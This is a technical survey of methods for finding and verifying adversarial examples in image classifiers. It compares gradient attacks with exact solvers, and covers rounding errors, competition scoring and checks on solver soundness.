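| Images and radius | Network | Correctly classified | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
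| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The solver gives a definite answer for most of these images, but the timeouts still matter when comparing networks. At radius 2/255, it proves fewer images robust for the wide CIFAR-10 network than for the standard one. However, the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide network and from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard one, so these results don't show which is more robust.

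## Choosing a method: what comparisons on the same networks show

A published success rate rarely shows how many adversarial examples the search missed. Studies that ran different searches on the same networks, seeds and radii give a better idea.

### Linear programs against L-BFGS

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) compared L-BFGS, the optimiser Szegedy and colleagues had used to find adversarial examples, with a search based on linear programs. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches between active and inactive. The search therefore keeps every unit in the state it has for the seed image and looks for the nearest image that gets the seed's second most likely label.

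They ran both searches on LeNet, a small network for MNIST, and counted the test images with an adversarial example within 20 levels out of 255. Each search took about 1.5 seconds per image. They then retrained the network for two rounds on the images one of the searches found, and measured again.

| Network | L-BFGS succeeded | Linear program succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
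| Retrained on L-BFGS images | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on linear-program images | 1.12% | 5.03% |

After the network was retrained on images generated by L-BFGS, failures measured with L-BFGS fell by a quarter, but those measured with the linear program fell by less than 3%. The network had overfitted to L-BFGS, and testing it with L-BFGS alone would have hidden this.

The linear program also misses adversarial examples, because it searches only the region where the same units are active as at the seed. At the two-pixel seed both units are inactive, so class B scores zero throughout that region and the program has no solution at any radius. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) proposed an attack that optimises over a network's linear regions. In the region where only $h_1$ is active, a linear program finds (0.575, 0.675), which is on the border between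 the classes and 0.175 from the seed.

The L-BFGS figures are now mainly of historical interest because that attack added the infinity norm to its loss as a single term. DL2 and later attacks avoid this, so the 2016 result is little evidence of how they perform.

### How close an attack comes to the smallest change

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much larger the Carlini-Wagner attack's changes were than the smallest possible ones. They ran 90 searches per network, using ten MNIST images and all nine wrong labels for each. Each search started from the adversarial image the attack had found, then used binary search with the exact solver Reluplex to find the smallest distance to within 0.001.

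On an ordinary network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, 38 of the solver's 90 searches finished. In those, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible distance averaged 0.038. On a copy of the network trained against PGD, 81 searches finished, and the averages were 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the smallest possible distance. On both networks, the solver's image was on average about 12% closer to the original than the attack's.

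The finished searches may not be typical. The reported averages imply that, on the ordinary network, the attack's distance averaged about 0.078 in the 52 searches that timed out, nearly twice the average for the finished ones. Nobody knows how much smaller the distances in those 52 searches could have been.

On individual images, the attack also often did much worse than its average. The smallest adversarial change was often 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and stopped at a local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much. The attack improved when it first took a small step towards the solver's image, but an attacker needs that image to do this.

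The attack would have been good enough for comparing the two networks. In the 35 searches that finished on both networks, PGD training raised the smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's distances rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

### How many images PGD missed

Later the same year, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced the solver MIPVerify and compared it with PGD on whole test sets. The table gives the share of test images that each search showed to be misclassified somewhere in the box, including images the network misclassifies unchanged. The solver had up to 1,200 seconds per image. "Certified" means certified training.

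| Network and training | Radius, 0 to 1 | Wrong without change | PGD | Solver | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 0 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 0 |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 0 |
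| Small convolutional, against PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 3.00% |
| One hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 16.45% |
| Residual, certified, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 0.31% |

The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for some on which PGD failed. In the first row, PGD found an adversarial example for 89% of the correctly classified images that had one. At radius 0.4, it did so for only 57%. PGD was most likely to miss an example when the nearest one was only just inside the radius.

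The solver had no timeouts in the first four rows, so its figures there are exact. For the network with one hidden layer, the true figure could be anywhere from 14.36% to 30.81%, so the number of images that PGD missed is also uncertain.

The two small convolutional networks at radius 0.1 have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but the solver took 3.5 seconds per image on the one with certified training and 136 seconds on the one trained against PGD. The first had an average of 121 ReLUs that could be either active or inactive within the box, and the second had 546. The number of these undecided ReLUs is therefore a better guide to solving time than the size of the network.

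Both kinds of search have improved a great deal since 2017, so the 57% is not an estimate for current attacks.

### The 2026 experiments: one attack, two losses

Flinkow and colleagues trained small networks with several differentiable logics, which turn conditions into losses, and then searched for violations of the conditions with Auto-PGD and the exact solver Marabou. They ran Auto-PGD once with the training loss and once with the loss from their own quantitative linear logic (QLL). They limited Marabou to 30 seconds per query.

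The table covers three of the conditions. The first is that a digit must keep its label. The second is that an item of clothing must score higher as its own class than as any type of footwear, and an item of footwear must score higher as its own class than as any type of clothing. The third is that a classifier that lists the visible faces of a die must never list two opposite faces. The figures are percentages of images, averaged over five training runs.

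| Condition and radius | Training logic | Attack failed, training loss | Attack failed, QLL loss | Solver: proved | Solver: counterexample | Solver: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.2 | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| Digits, 0.2 | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 63.2 | 26.4 |
| Digits, 0.2 | QLL | 67.7 | same loss | 46.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| Clothing and footwear, 0.1 | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 36.6 |
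| Dice, 4/255 | QLL | 95.6 | 95.3 | 69.7 | 27.9 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the attack failed on almost every digit with the Gödel logic loss, which scores an "and" by its worst part. With the QLL loss it succeeded on almost every digit, as did the solver, so the apparent gap between attack and solver came from the choice of loss.

DL2's loss did badly because it is flat wherever a condition holds. DL2 queries don't have this problem, so 70.4% and 99.8% are not their failure rates.

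Flinkow and colleagues conclude that attacks typically make networks look far more reliable than they are. Evaluating that conclusion requires separating the solver's timeouts from the violations it found. For the digits with QLL training, the solver proved 46.0% of images safe, found violations for 24.0% and timed out on 30.0%. The attack found violations for 32.3%, more than the solver did, and failed on the other 67.7%. The images on which the attack failed and the solver gave no proof may therefore all be timeouts, in which case the attack missed none of the violations the solver found.

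On the dice photographs, the attack clearly missed violations. The solver found violations for 27.9% of images and timed out on only 2.4%, while the attack with the QLL loss found violations for 4.7%. Even at half the radius, the solver found them for 10.3%. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and the test set has only 68 photographs.

The solver ran on a random subset of the test images, while the attack ran on the whole set, so differences of a few points mean little. Results also varied widely between training runs, and the 70.4% for DL2 has a standard deviation of 34 points.

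### Running an attack before the solver

The simplest way to combine an attack with a solver is to run the attack first and give the solver only the images on which the attack fails. A successful attack can also narrow the solver's search for the nearest adversarial image. If the attack finds one at distance 0.2, the nearest can't be farther away, so the solver can ignore everything beyond that distance.

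Tjeng and colleagues found that computing the bounds on each ReLU's input over the full pixel range, instead of only the box around the seed, raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents Agrify, a tool that uses PGD to set the size of the box and then looks for the nearest adversarial example with a mixed-integer solver. The table shows the total time for the first 100 MNIST test images at a radius of 15/255. Venus is another exact solver.

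| Network | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 ReLUs | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s |
| 60 ReLUs | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s |
| 1,024 ReLUs | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s |
| 500 ReLUs, certified training | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s |

Agrify was 3 to 36 times as fast as MIPVerify and produced the same number of proofs and counterexamples. The paper's abstract gives a speedup of up to 69 times, but its reported times don't support that figure. Venus was faster on three of the four networks, but it had the easier task of deciding only whether an adversarial example exists within the radius.

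Agrify's speed is only partly due to the attack. Agrify also computes its bounds by a different method from MIPVerify's and by default considers only the second most likely label. That default is risky for a proof, since a third label might score highest somewhere in the box. The attack's image must also have a label that the solver's query accepts. If the query is for a "5", an image labelled "3" doesn't limit how far away the nearest "5" can be.

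### Letting branch and bound guide the attack

Attacks and solvers can also work together during the search. The solver in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) repeatedly runs a gradient attack with different settings. The solver in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) uses less computation. Each time it computes a linear bound, it runs the network on the image at which that bound is reached.

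The two-pixel classifier shows why this can succeed where gradients fail. Suppose a solver splits on $h_1$ at radius 0.2. In the case where $h_1$ is active, the linear limit on B's score is

$$1.375\,x_1 + 0.625\,x_2 - 0.8125,$$

which is highest at (0.6, 0.7). The limit there is 0.45. B's actual score is only 0.3, but that is enough to beat A's 0.25, so the solver has found an adversarial example. In the case where $h_1$ is inactive, the limit is highest at (0.6, 0.3), which is also an adversarial example.

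In 2022, Huan Zhang and colleagues turned branch and bound into an attack. The attack doesn't have to prove anything, so it can drop unpromising cases that an exact solver would have to finish.

### Rewriting a condition so that ordinary attacks apply

Standard attacks search for a change of label, but many queries specify other conditions. In 2021, Shriver and colleagues proposed rewriting such queries as queries about labels. For the clothing condition, one can add a final layer with two outputs. If the seed is a coat, the output for "condition met" is the coat logit, and the output for "condition violated" is the highest of the three footwear logits. Any attack that changes the new network's label has found a violation of the original condition.

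The rewriting lets people use well-tested attack code for unusual conditions, but some losses no longer work. AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss needs a third logit, which a network with two outputs doesn't have. The plain difference between the two outputs still works.

### Comparisons that are missing

No published study appears to have run DL2's query engine and a current PGD attack on the same constrained queries. A fair test would use the same networks, seeds and conditions, give both searches the same number of forward and backward passes, and include queries that link neighbouring pixels. If a query specifies only a radius and a wrong label, PGD probably does better, because it has no distance term to balance against the label term. When a query links pixels, both methods usually depend on penalties in the loss, so it is hard to predict which would do better.

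Exact solvers rarely finish on large networks, so for most of these networks nobody knows how many adversarial examples the best attacks miss. Benchmarks such as the one by Cinà and colleagues compare attacks only with each other.

### Which method for which purpose

Exact solvers handle more kinds of constraint than the usual benchmarks use. Tjeng and colleagues note that MIPVerify accepts any set of permitted images made up of regions with flat faces. Masks, linear contrast conditions and the box with a hole in the deer query all qualify, but a Euclidean ball does not. MIPVerify also requires the network to be piecewise linear. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that branch and bound can work on other networks too, if suitable bounds are available for their functions.

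For a whole test set, a short time limit may be enough. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) reduced the solver's time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. At radius 2/255, the total time for the networks from one training method fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. The set of networks with the best trade-offs between accuracy and proved robustness stayed the same.

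In the table below, "small" means at most a few thousand undecided ReLUs, and often far fewer. The times are rough guides from the studies in this report.

| Purpose | Network and access | Method | Time or model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one adversarial example | Any size, weights available | Auto-PGD with a logit-based loss, random restarts and several target labels | Up to a few thousand passes |
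| Find one adversarial example | Any size, scores only | A score-based attack such as DeepSearch or Square Attack | Hundreds of calls if undefended, more otherwise |
| Find one adversarial example | Any size, label only | A label-only attack | Usually more calls than with scores |
| Find the smallest change | Small, weights available | An attack for a first distance, then MIPVerify or binary search with a solver | Seconds to hours per image |
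| Measure a test set | Small or certified training, weights available | Attacks first, then a solver on the remaining images, with timeouts reported separately | Often 100 s or less per image |
| Measure a test set | Large, weights available | AutoAttack plus attacks designed for the defence; the result is only an upper limit on robustness | Thousands of passes per image |
| Prove that no example exists | Small or certified training, weights available | Branch and bound, such as α,β-CROWN | Seconds to 20 minutes per image |
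| Prove that no example exists | Large, weights available | Branch and bound on a narrower query, such as one with few free pixels | Up to 20 minutes, with frequent timeouts |
| Prove that no example exists | Any size, no weights | No practical method | – |
| Impose a mask or per-pixel limits | Any size, weights available | PGD with adjusted clipping | As for an ordinary attack |
| Impose linear conditions that link pixels | Small, weights available | A mixed-integer solver | Minutes or more |
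| Impose linked or non-linear conditions | Too large for a solver, weights available | DL2, or PGD with a penalty, followed by a check of every condition | Seconds to minutes, with no proof if it fails |

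## Checking a found image or a reported absence

The image a search holds in memory often differs slightly from the one the classifier will receive. Like rounding to whole levels, this difference can move an adversarial image back into its original class if it lies barely across the border between two classes. A report that no adversarial image exists needs different checks, on the proof and on the solver that produced it.

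### Replaying a found image

The order of the checks matters because saving an image can change the result of every later check.

1. Run the seed's file through the deployed classifier, the program people will actually use, with its own resizing and scaling. If the seed gets a wrong label, the query was pointless.
2. Save the found image in the format the classifier reads and load it again. Use the reloaded image from here on.
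3. Run the deployed classifier on it and record all the logits as well as the label.
4. Recompute the query's label condition from those logits. A targeted query needs the named class to beat every other class.
5. Recompute the distance from the two files.
6. Check the pixel range on the image as it was before saving, because the saved file can't show a violation. Depending on the software, a value of 275 becomes 255 or wraps around to 19.
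7. Count the values outside the mask that differ from the seed. The count must be zero. Check any contrast conditions as well.
8. Repeat the run with a different batch size (the number of images processed together) and on any other hardware the classifier will use.

The distance check can also give a wrong result because image files usually load as unsigned 8-bit numbers, which can't be negative. Subtracting 104 from 100 then gives 252 instead of −4. Converting both images to ordinary integers before subtracting avoids this.

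PNG keeps every stored value, but JPEG alters pixels all over the picture, so a masked image saved as JPEG will usually fail the mask check. If the real system compresses every image it receives, the mask should apply to the image before compression, and the label should come from the compressed image.

A search can produce false finds if it prepares images differently from the deployed classifier. One may read the colours in the order red, green, blue and the other in reverse, or the search may have normalised an image that the classifier then normalises again. Resizing is harder to handle. If the deployed classifier shrinks large photographs before labelling them, a change found on the small version has to survive the shrinking, and the simplest way to ensure this is to include the shrinking in the search.

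### Ties and rounding

At radius 0.175 in the two-pixel classifier, a solver that treats > as ≥ reports ties as adversarial images. One such image is (0.575, 0.325), where both classes score 0.25. When the image is run through the classifier again, most software breaks the tie in favour of the class listed first, which is A here, so the label hasn't changed.

Rounding can also break the tie. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of binary digits, so computers store 0.575 and 0.325 only approximately. In 64-bit arithmetic, the difference between the stored values is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ less than 0.25, so A wins. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors cancel and the classes tie.

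Distances have the same problem. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.4 + 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.6, and subtracting 0.4 again gives slightly more than 0.2. An attack that clips the first pixel to the seed plus the radius can therefore return an image just outside the box. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, avoid this by moving each limit inwards, one representable number at a time, until the distance is within the radius in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Whole-number pixel levels don't have this problem, because computers store small integers exactly.

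The best protection against a false find is to require the wrong label to lead by a small margin that is larger than the differences between repeated runs. This also rejects some genuine finds very close to the decision boundary.

### What the solver competition accepts

The yearly solver competition has had to set rules for these problems, and it counts a disputed violation only if the tool's counterexample works. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one gains 10, so a tool that guesses must be right 15 times out of 16 to break even.

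The organisers of the 2025 competition ignored the network outputs that the tools reported and ran each submitted input again in ONNX Runtime, a common program for running networks. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a condition on one computer and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of one millionth when checking for a violation. With this tolerance, more counterexamples count as valid, so more claimed proofs count as wrong.

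| Tool | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule.

But a tolerance that also applies to the input limits enlarges the box, so a query with no solution can gain one. One tool could then prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both results would be correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore allowed no tolerance on the input. If the input is valid but the output satisfies the condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

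They also fixed the version of ONNX Runtime and ran it on the CPU, which makes the verdicts repeatable. They concede that a borderline image may still get a different verdict in other software.

In the 2026 results, wrong answers carried such a heavy penalty that NeuralSAT scored −3,270 points on the sentence classifiers despite giving 963 right answers and only 86 wrong ones. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers in the main track, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. Replaying those counterexamples before submission would have revealed the bug.

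### When "none exists" is not a proof

If a tool times out, crashes or runs out of memory, the result is "unknown". If it splits an untargeted query into nine targeted ones, a single timeout makes the whole result "unknown", unless another of the nine finds an adversarial image.

Some tools also print "unsatisfiable" without a proof. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most promising ones with an optimiser, and reports "unsatisfiable" if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that the method can report "unsatisfiable" when a violation exists.

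On the CIFAR-100 networks in 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. At least 19 queries therefore received both, so one of the two answers to each must be wrong. The strict scoring gave both tools full credit and ranked NNV first on that benchmark. With the tolerance, NNV's count of wrong answers rose by 19. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees and probably produced these "proofs".

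A solver can also correctly return "unsatisfiable" because the conditions on the input contradict each other, as they may when the seed and the radius use different pixel scales. No image satisfies such conditions, so the result is not evidence that the network is robust. A quick test is to delete the condition on the label and run the query again. If the input conditions are consistent, the solver should return an image immediately, since the seed itself usually satisfies them.

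### How rounding can invalidate a proof

Most solvers model an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after almost every step, and many solvers round too. Jia and Rinard showed that, because of these rounding errors, a box can contain an adversarial image even when an exact solver has reported that it contains none.

They used MIPVerify and two small networks trained against PGD, one for MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and one for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Their method has three steps:

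1. Darken a test image until the solver only just calls the network robust there. Darkening it further, by less than one part in ten million, changes the solver's answer.
2. Use the solver to find the image in the box where the correct label has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that image, keeping each one that lowers the lead in the real software, for up to 1,000 rounds.

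The last step works because such tiny changes alter the rounding errors, which shift the logits almost at random. Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each collection with five ways of computing the convolutional layers, 320 cases in all. They found an adversarial image in 82 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

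The first step deliberately moves each seed to where the proof barely holds, so this success rate of about a quarter doesn't apply to ordinary test images. CROWN, which computes linear limits without splitting, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its looser limits act as a safety margin, but Jia and Rinard also fooled CROWN with a network built specifically to exploit its rounding.

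Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor. This margin still seems sensible for ordinary networks, but a user who receives a network from an untrusted source can't rely on it.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, go further and argue that solvers are checking the wrong object. Even a solver that bounds the ideal network perfectly may say nothing reliable about the deployed one, whose output depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. For example, 32-bit arithmetic can't represent 16,777,217, so

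$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216$$

gives 0 when the computer works from left to right. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1, and so does 32-bit arithmetic if the subtraction comes first.

They built neurons that compute such sums and wired them into an MNIST network as a switch. With its weights unchanged, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics card, went from 0.11% to 98.11% accuracy when only the batch size changed, from 1 to 10.

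Szász and colleagues then tested ten solver configurations on four such networks, including versions of MIPVerify and β-CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks, and six missed it in three. Every configuration missed it in the network that detects the arithmetic's precision, and this network did show the behaviour in deployment. They also all missed it in a network that never showed the behaviour in any deployment environment the researchers tried, so that failure remains theoretical.

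These networks are deliberately sabotaged and would not arise by accident, but ordinary components can also behave unexpectedly in smaller ways. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function some networks use in place of the ReLU. It never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. A proof that assumes it never decreases may therefore fail for the real program.

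Rounding errors have several partial remedies. A solver can round every limit outwards to cover the error, which works if it has the correct precision and order of operations. PyRAT's developers promise this kind of soundness on a CPU. Exact fractions would remove the solver's own errors, but the proof would describe an ideal network that nobody runs. Networks restricted to coarse, evenly spaced values avoid the problem if the spacing exceeds any possible rounding error. A proof should therefore come with the precision, software and hardware it covers, and the deployed system should use the same ones.

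### Planted counterexamples

Solvers also contain ordinary programming errors. These are hard to notice because a false proof looks the same as a real one until someone finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such errors with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Twenty-six small networks were trained on random data, mostly 5 × 5 images with two classes. Each network has ten seeds with a planted point, a point near the edge of the seed's box that the network is trained to mislabel. One part of the training loss gives the wrong label a slight lead at that point, with a target of 0.01. Larger leads made the points easier to find. The other part trains the network to resist PGD everywhere else in the box. Each network also has ten seeds without a planted point, so that a solver's developers can't assume that every query is satisfiable.

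The planted points then had to survive PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack, and 206 of the 260 did. A gradient attack can easily step over the small misclassified regions around such points. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the points lay on average only 0.0003 and 0.0007 from the border where the label becomes correct again, in boxes with radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

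The table lists every network for which a solver reported a false proof. Where there are two numbers, the first is for splitting on neurons and the second for splitting on inputs.

| Network | Planted | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, colour, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, grey, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9, 6 | 9, 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, colour, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |
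| Vision transformer, grey, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, colour, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a software library. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its mean, and the library assumed that neighbouring blocks never overlap. In these networks they do, and the library returned wrong limits without any warning. Its developers have since fixed the error. Agreement between two solvers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

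The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect its interaction with an external solver. The same version had reported every vision-transformer query in the 2023 competition as proved. No other tool found a counterexample for any of these queries, so comparing the tools' results could not reveal the mistake.

Passing such a test is only modest evidence that a solver is sound, because a solver that always timed out would also pass. PyRAT made no false claims, but it found none of the planted points and so gave no answer on any of them.

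The 2026 competition included 60 queries of this type, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer in the main track, and Vibecheck gave none. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples, so some searches can find points that are hidden from ordinary attacks.

Anyone who has an adversarial image found by an attack can run a simpler version of the test by switching off the solver's own attack and querying a box that contains the image. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", either the solver or the query file is wrong.

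### Does the image still deserve its label?

None of these checks tests whether the change has altered what the image shows, and on MNIST the allowed changes can be large. At a radius of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6. A faint stroke with a value of 0.4 can vanish, and the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 can nearly close, so a classifier that labels the altered 3 as an 8 may well be right.

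*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* calls ordinary adversarial examples sensitivity examples. In the reverse case, an invariance example, the true label changes but the classifier's label stays the same. If every change within the radius preserves the true label, invariance examples can exist only beyond it, so making a classifier robust within the radius does no harm there.

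If the box contains an image of another digit, a classifier that labels this image correctly fails the robustness test. An "unsatisfiable" result for such a box, which counts as passing, would prove that the classifier mislabels the image.

Checking whether this happens requires human judges. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a study in which 40 people labelled 100 images. Half were unmodified MNIST digits, and the rest had been altered to change what people see without changing the classifier's label. Some alterations had a limit on the number of changed pixels, and others had an infinity-norm limit. An alteration counted as successful if people's label changed.

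Without the unmodified digits, nobody could tell whether people disagreed because of the alterations or because of untidy handwriting. The sample is small, with about 25 images for each kind of limit, so one image shifts a success rate by about four percentage points. The study also compares classifiers with people only on the successful alterations, so the agreement rates don't show how often a change of a given size alters the label.

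A study of found adversarial images can use the same design. The judges should see each image without its seed or the classifier's answer, mixed with unmodified images, and say what it shows. Whether they notice the change is a separate question, since people may notice a change immediately and still give the image its old label. Answering that question requires showing them the seed as well.

### The dispute over norms

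Critics object that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary because a handwritten digit looks the same after it moves one pixel to the right, even though some pixels change from black to white, the largest possible infinity-norm distance. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued in 2018 that it isn't sufficient. In online studies with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, participants often gave different labels to two images within the norm limits researchers commonly used.

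If a change with a small norm can alter what an image shows, some reported adversarial examples are false because the new label is justified. If harmless changes such as small shifts and rotations can have a large norm, a proof of robustness leaves out many of them, even though they could still fool the classifier.

Defenders of norms reply that a norm gives a precise, repeatable test, whereas two groups of human judges may disagree about the same pair of images. An exact solver also needs a formula for the set of images it must search, and nobody can write one for "everything a person would still call a seven". A norm can be useful for comparing two attacks or two networks even if it doesn't match human vision.

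This reply justifies using norms to define a search, but the search result still doesn't establish what people see. How much this matters depends on the radius. A change of one or two levels out of 255 is very unlikely to alter what a photograph shows, so a mislabelled image at that distance is almost certainly a real failure. At the radii of 0.3 and 0.4 common for MNIST, it is much less safe to assume that the content is unchanged, and people should look at the images before anyone counts them as failures.
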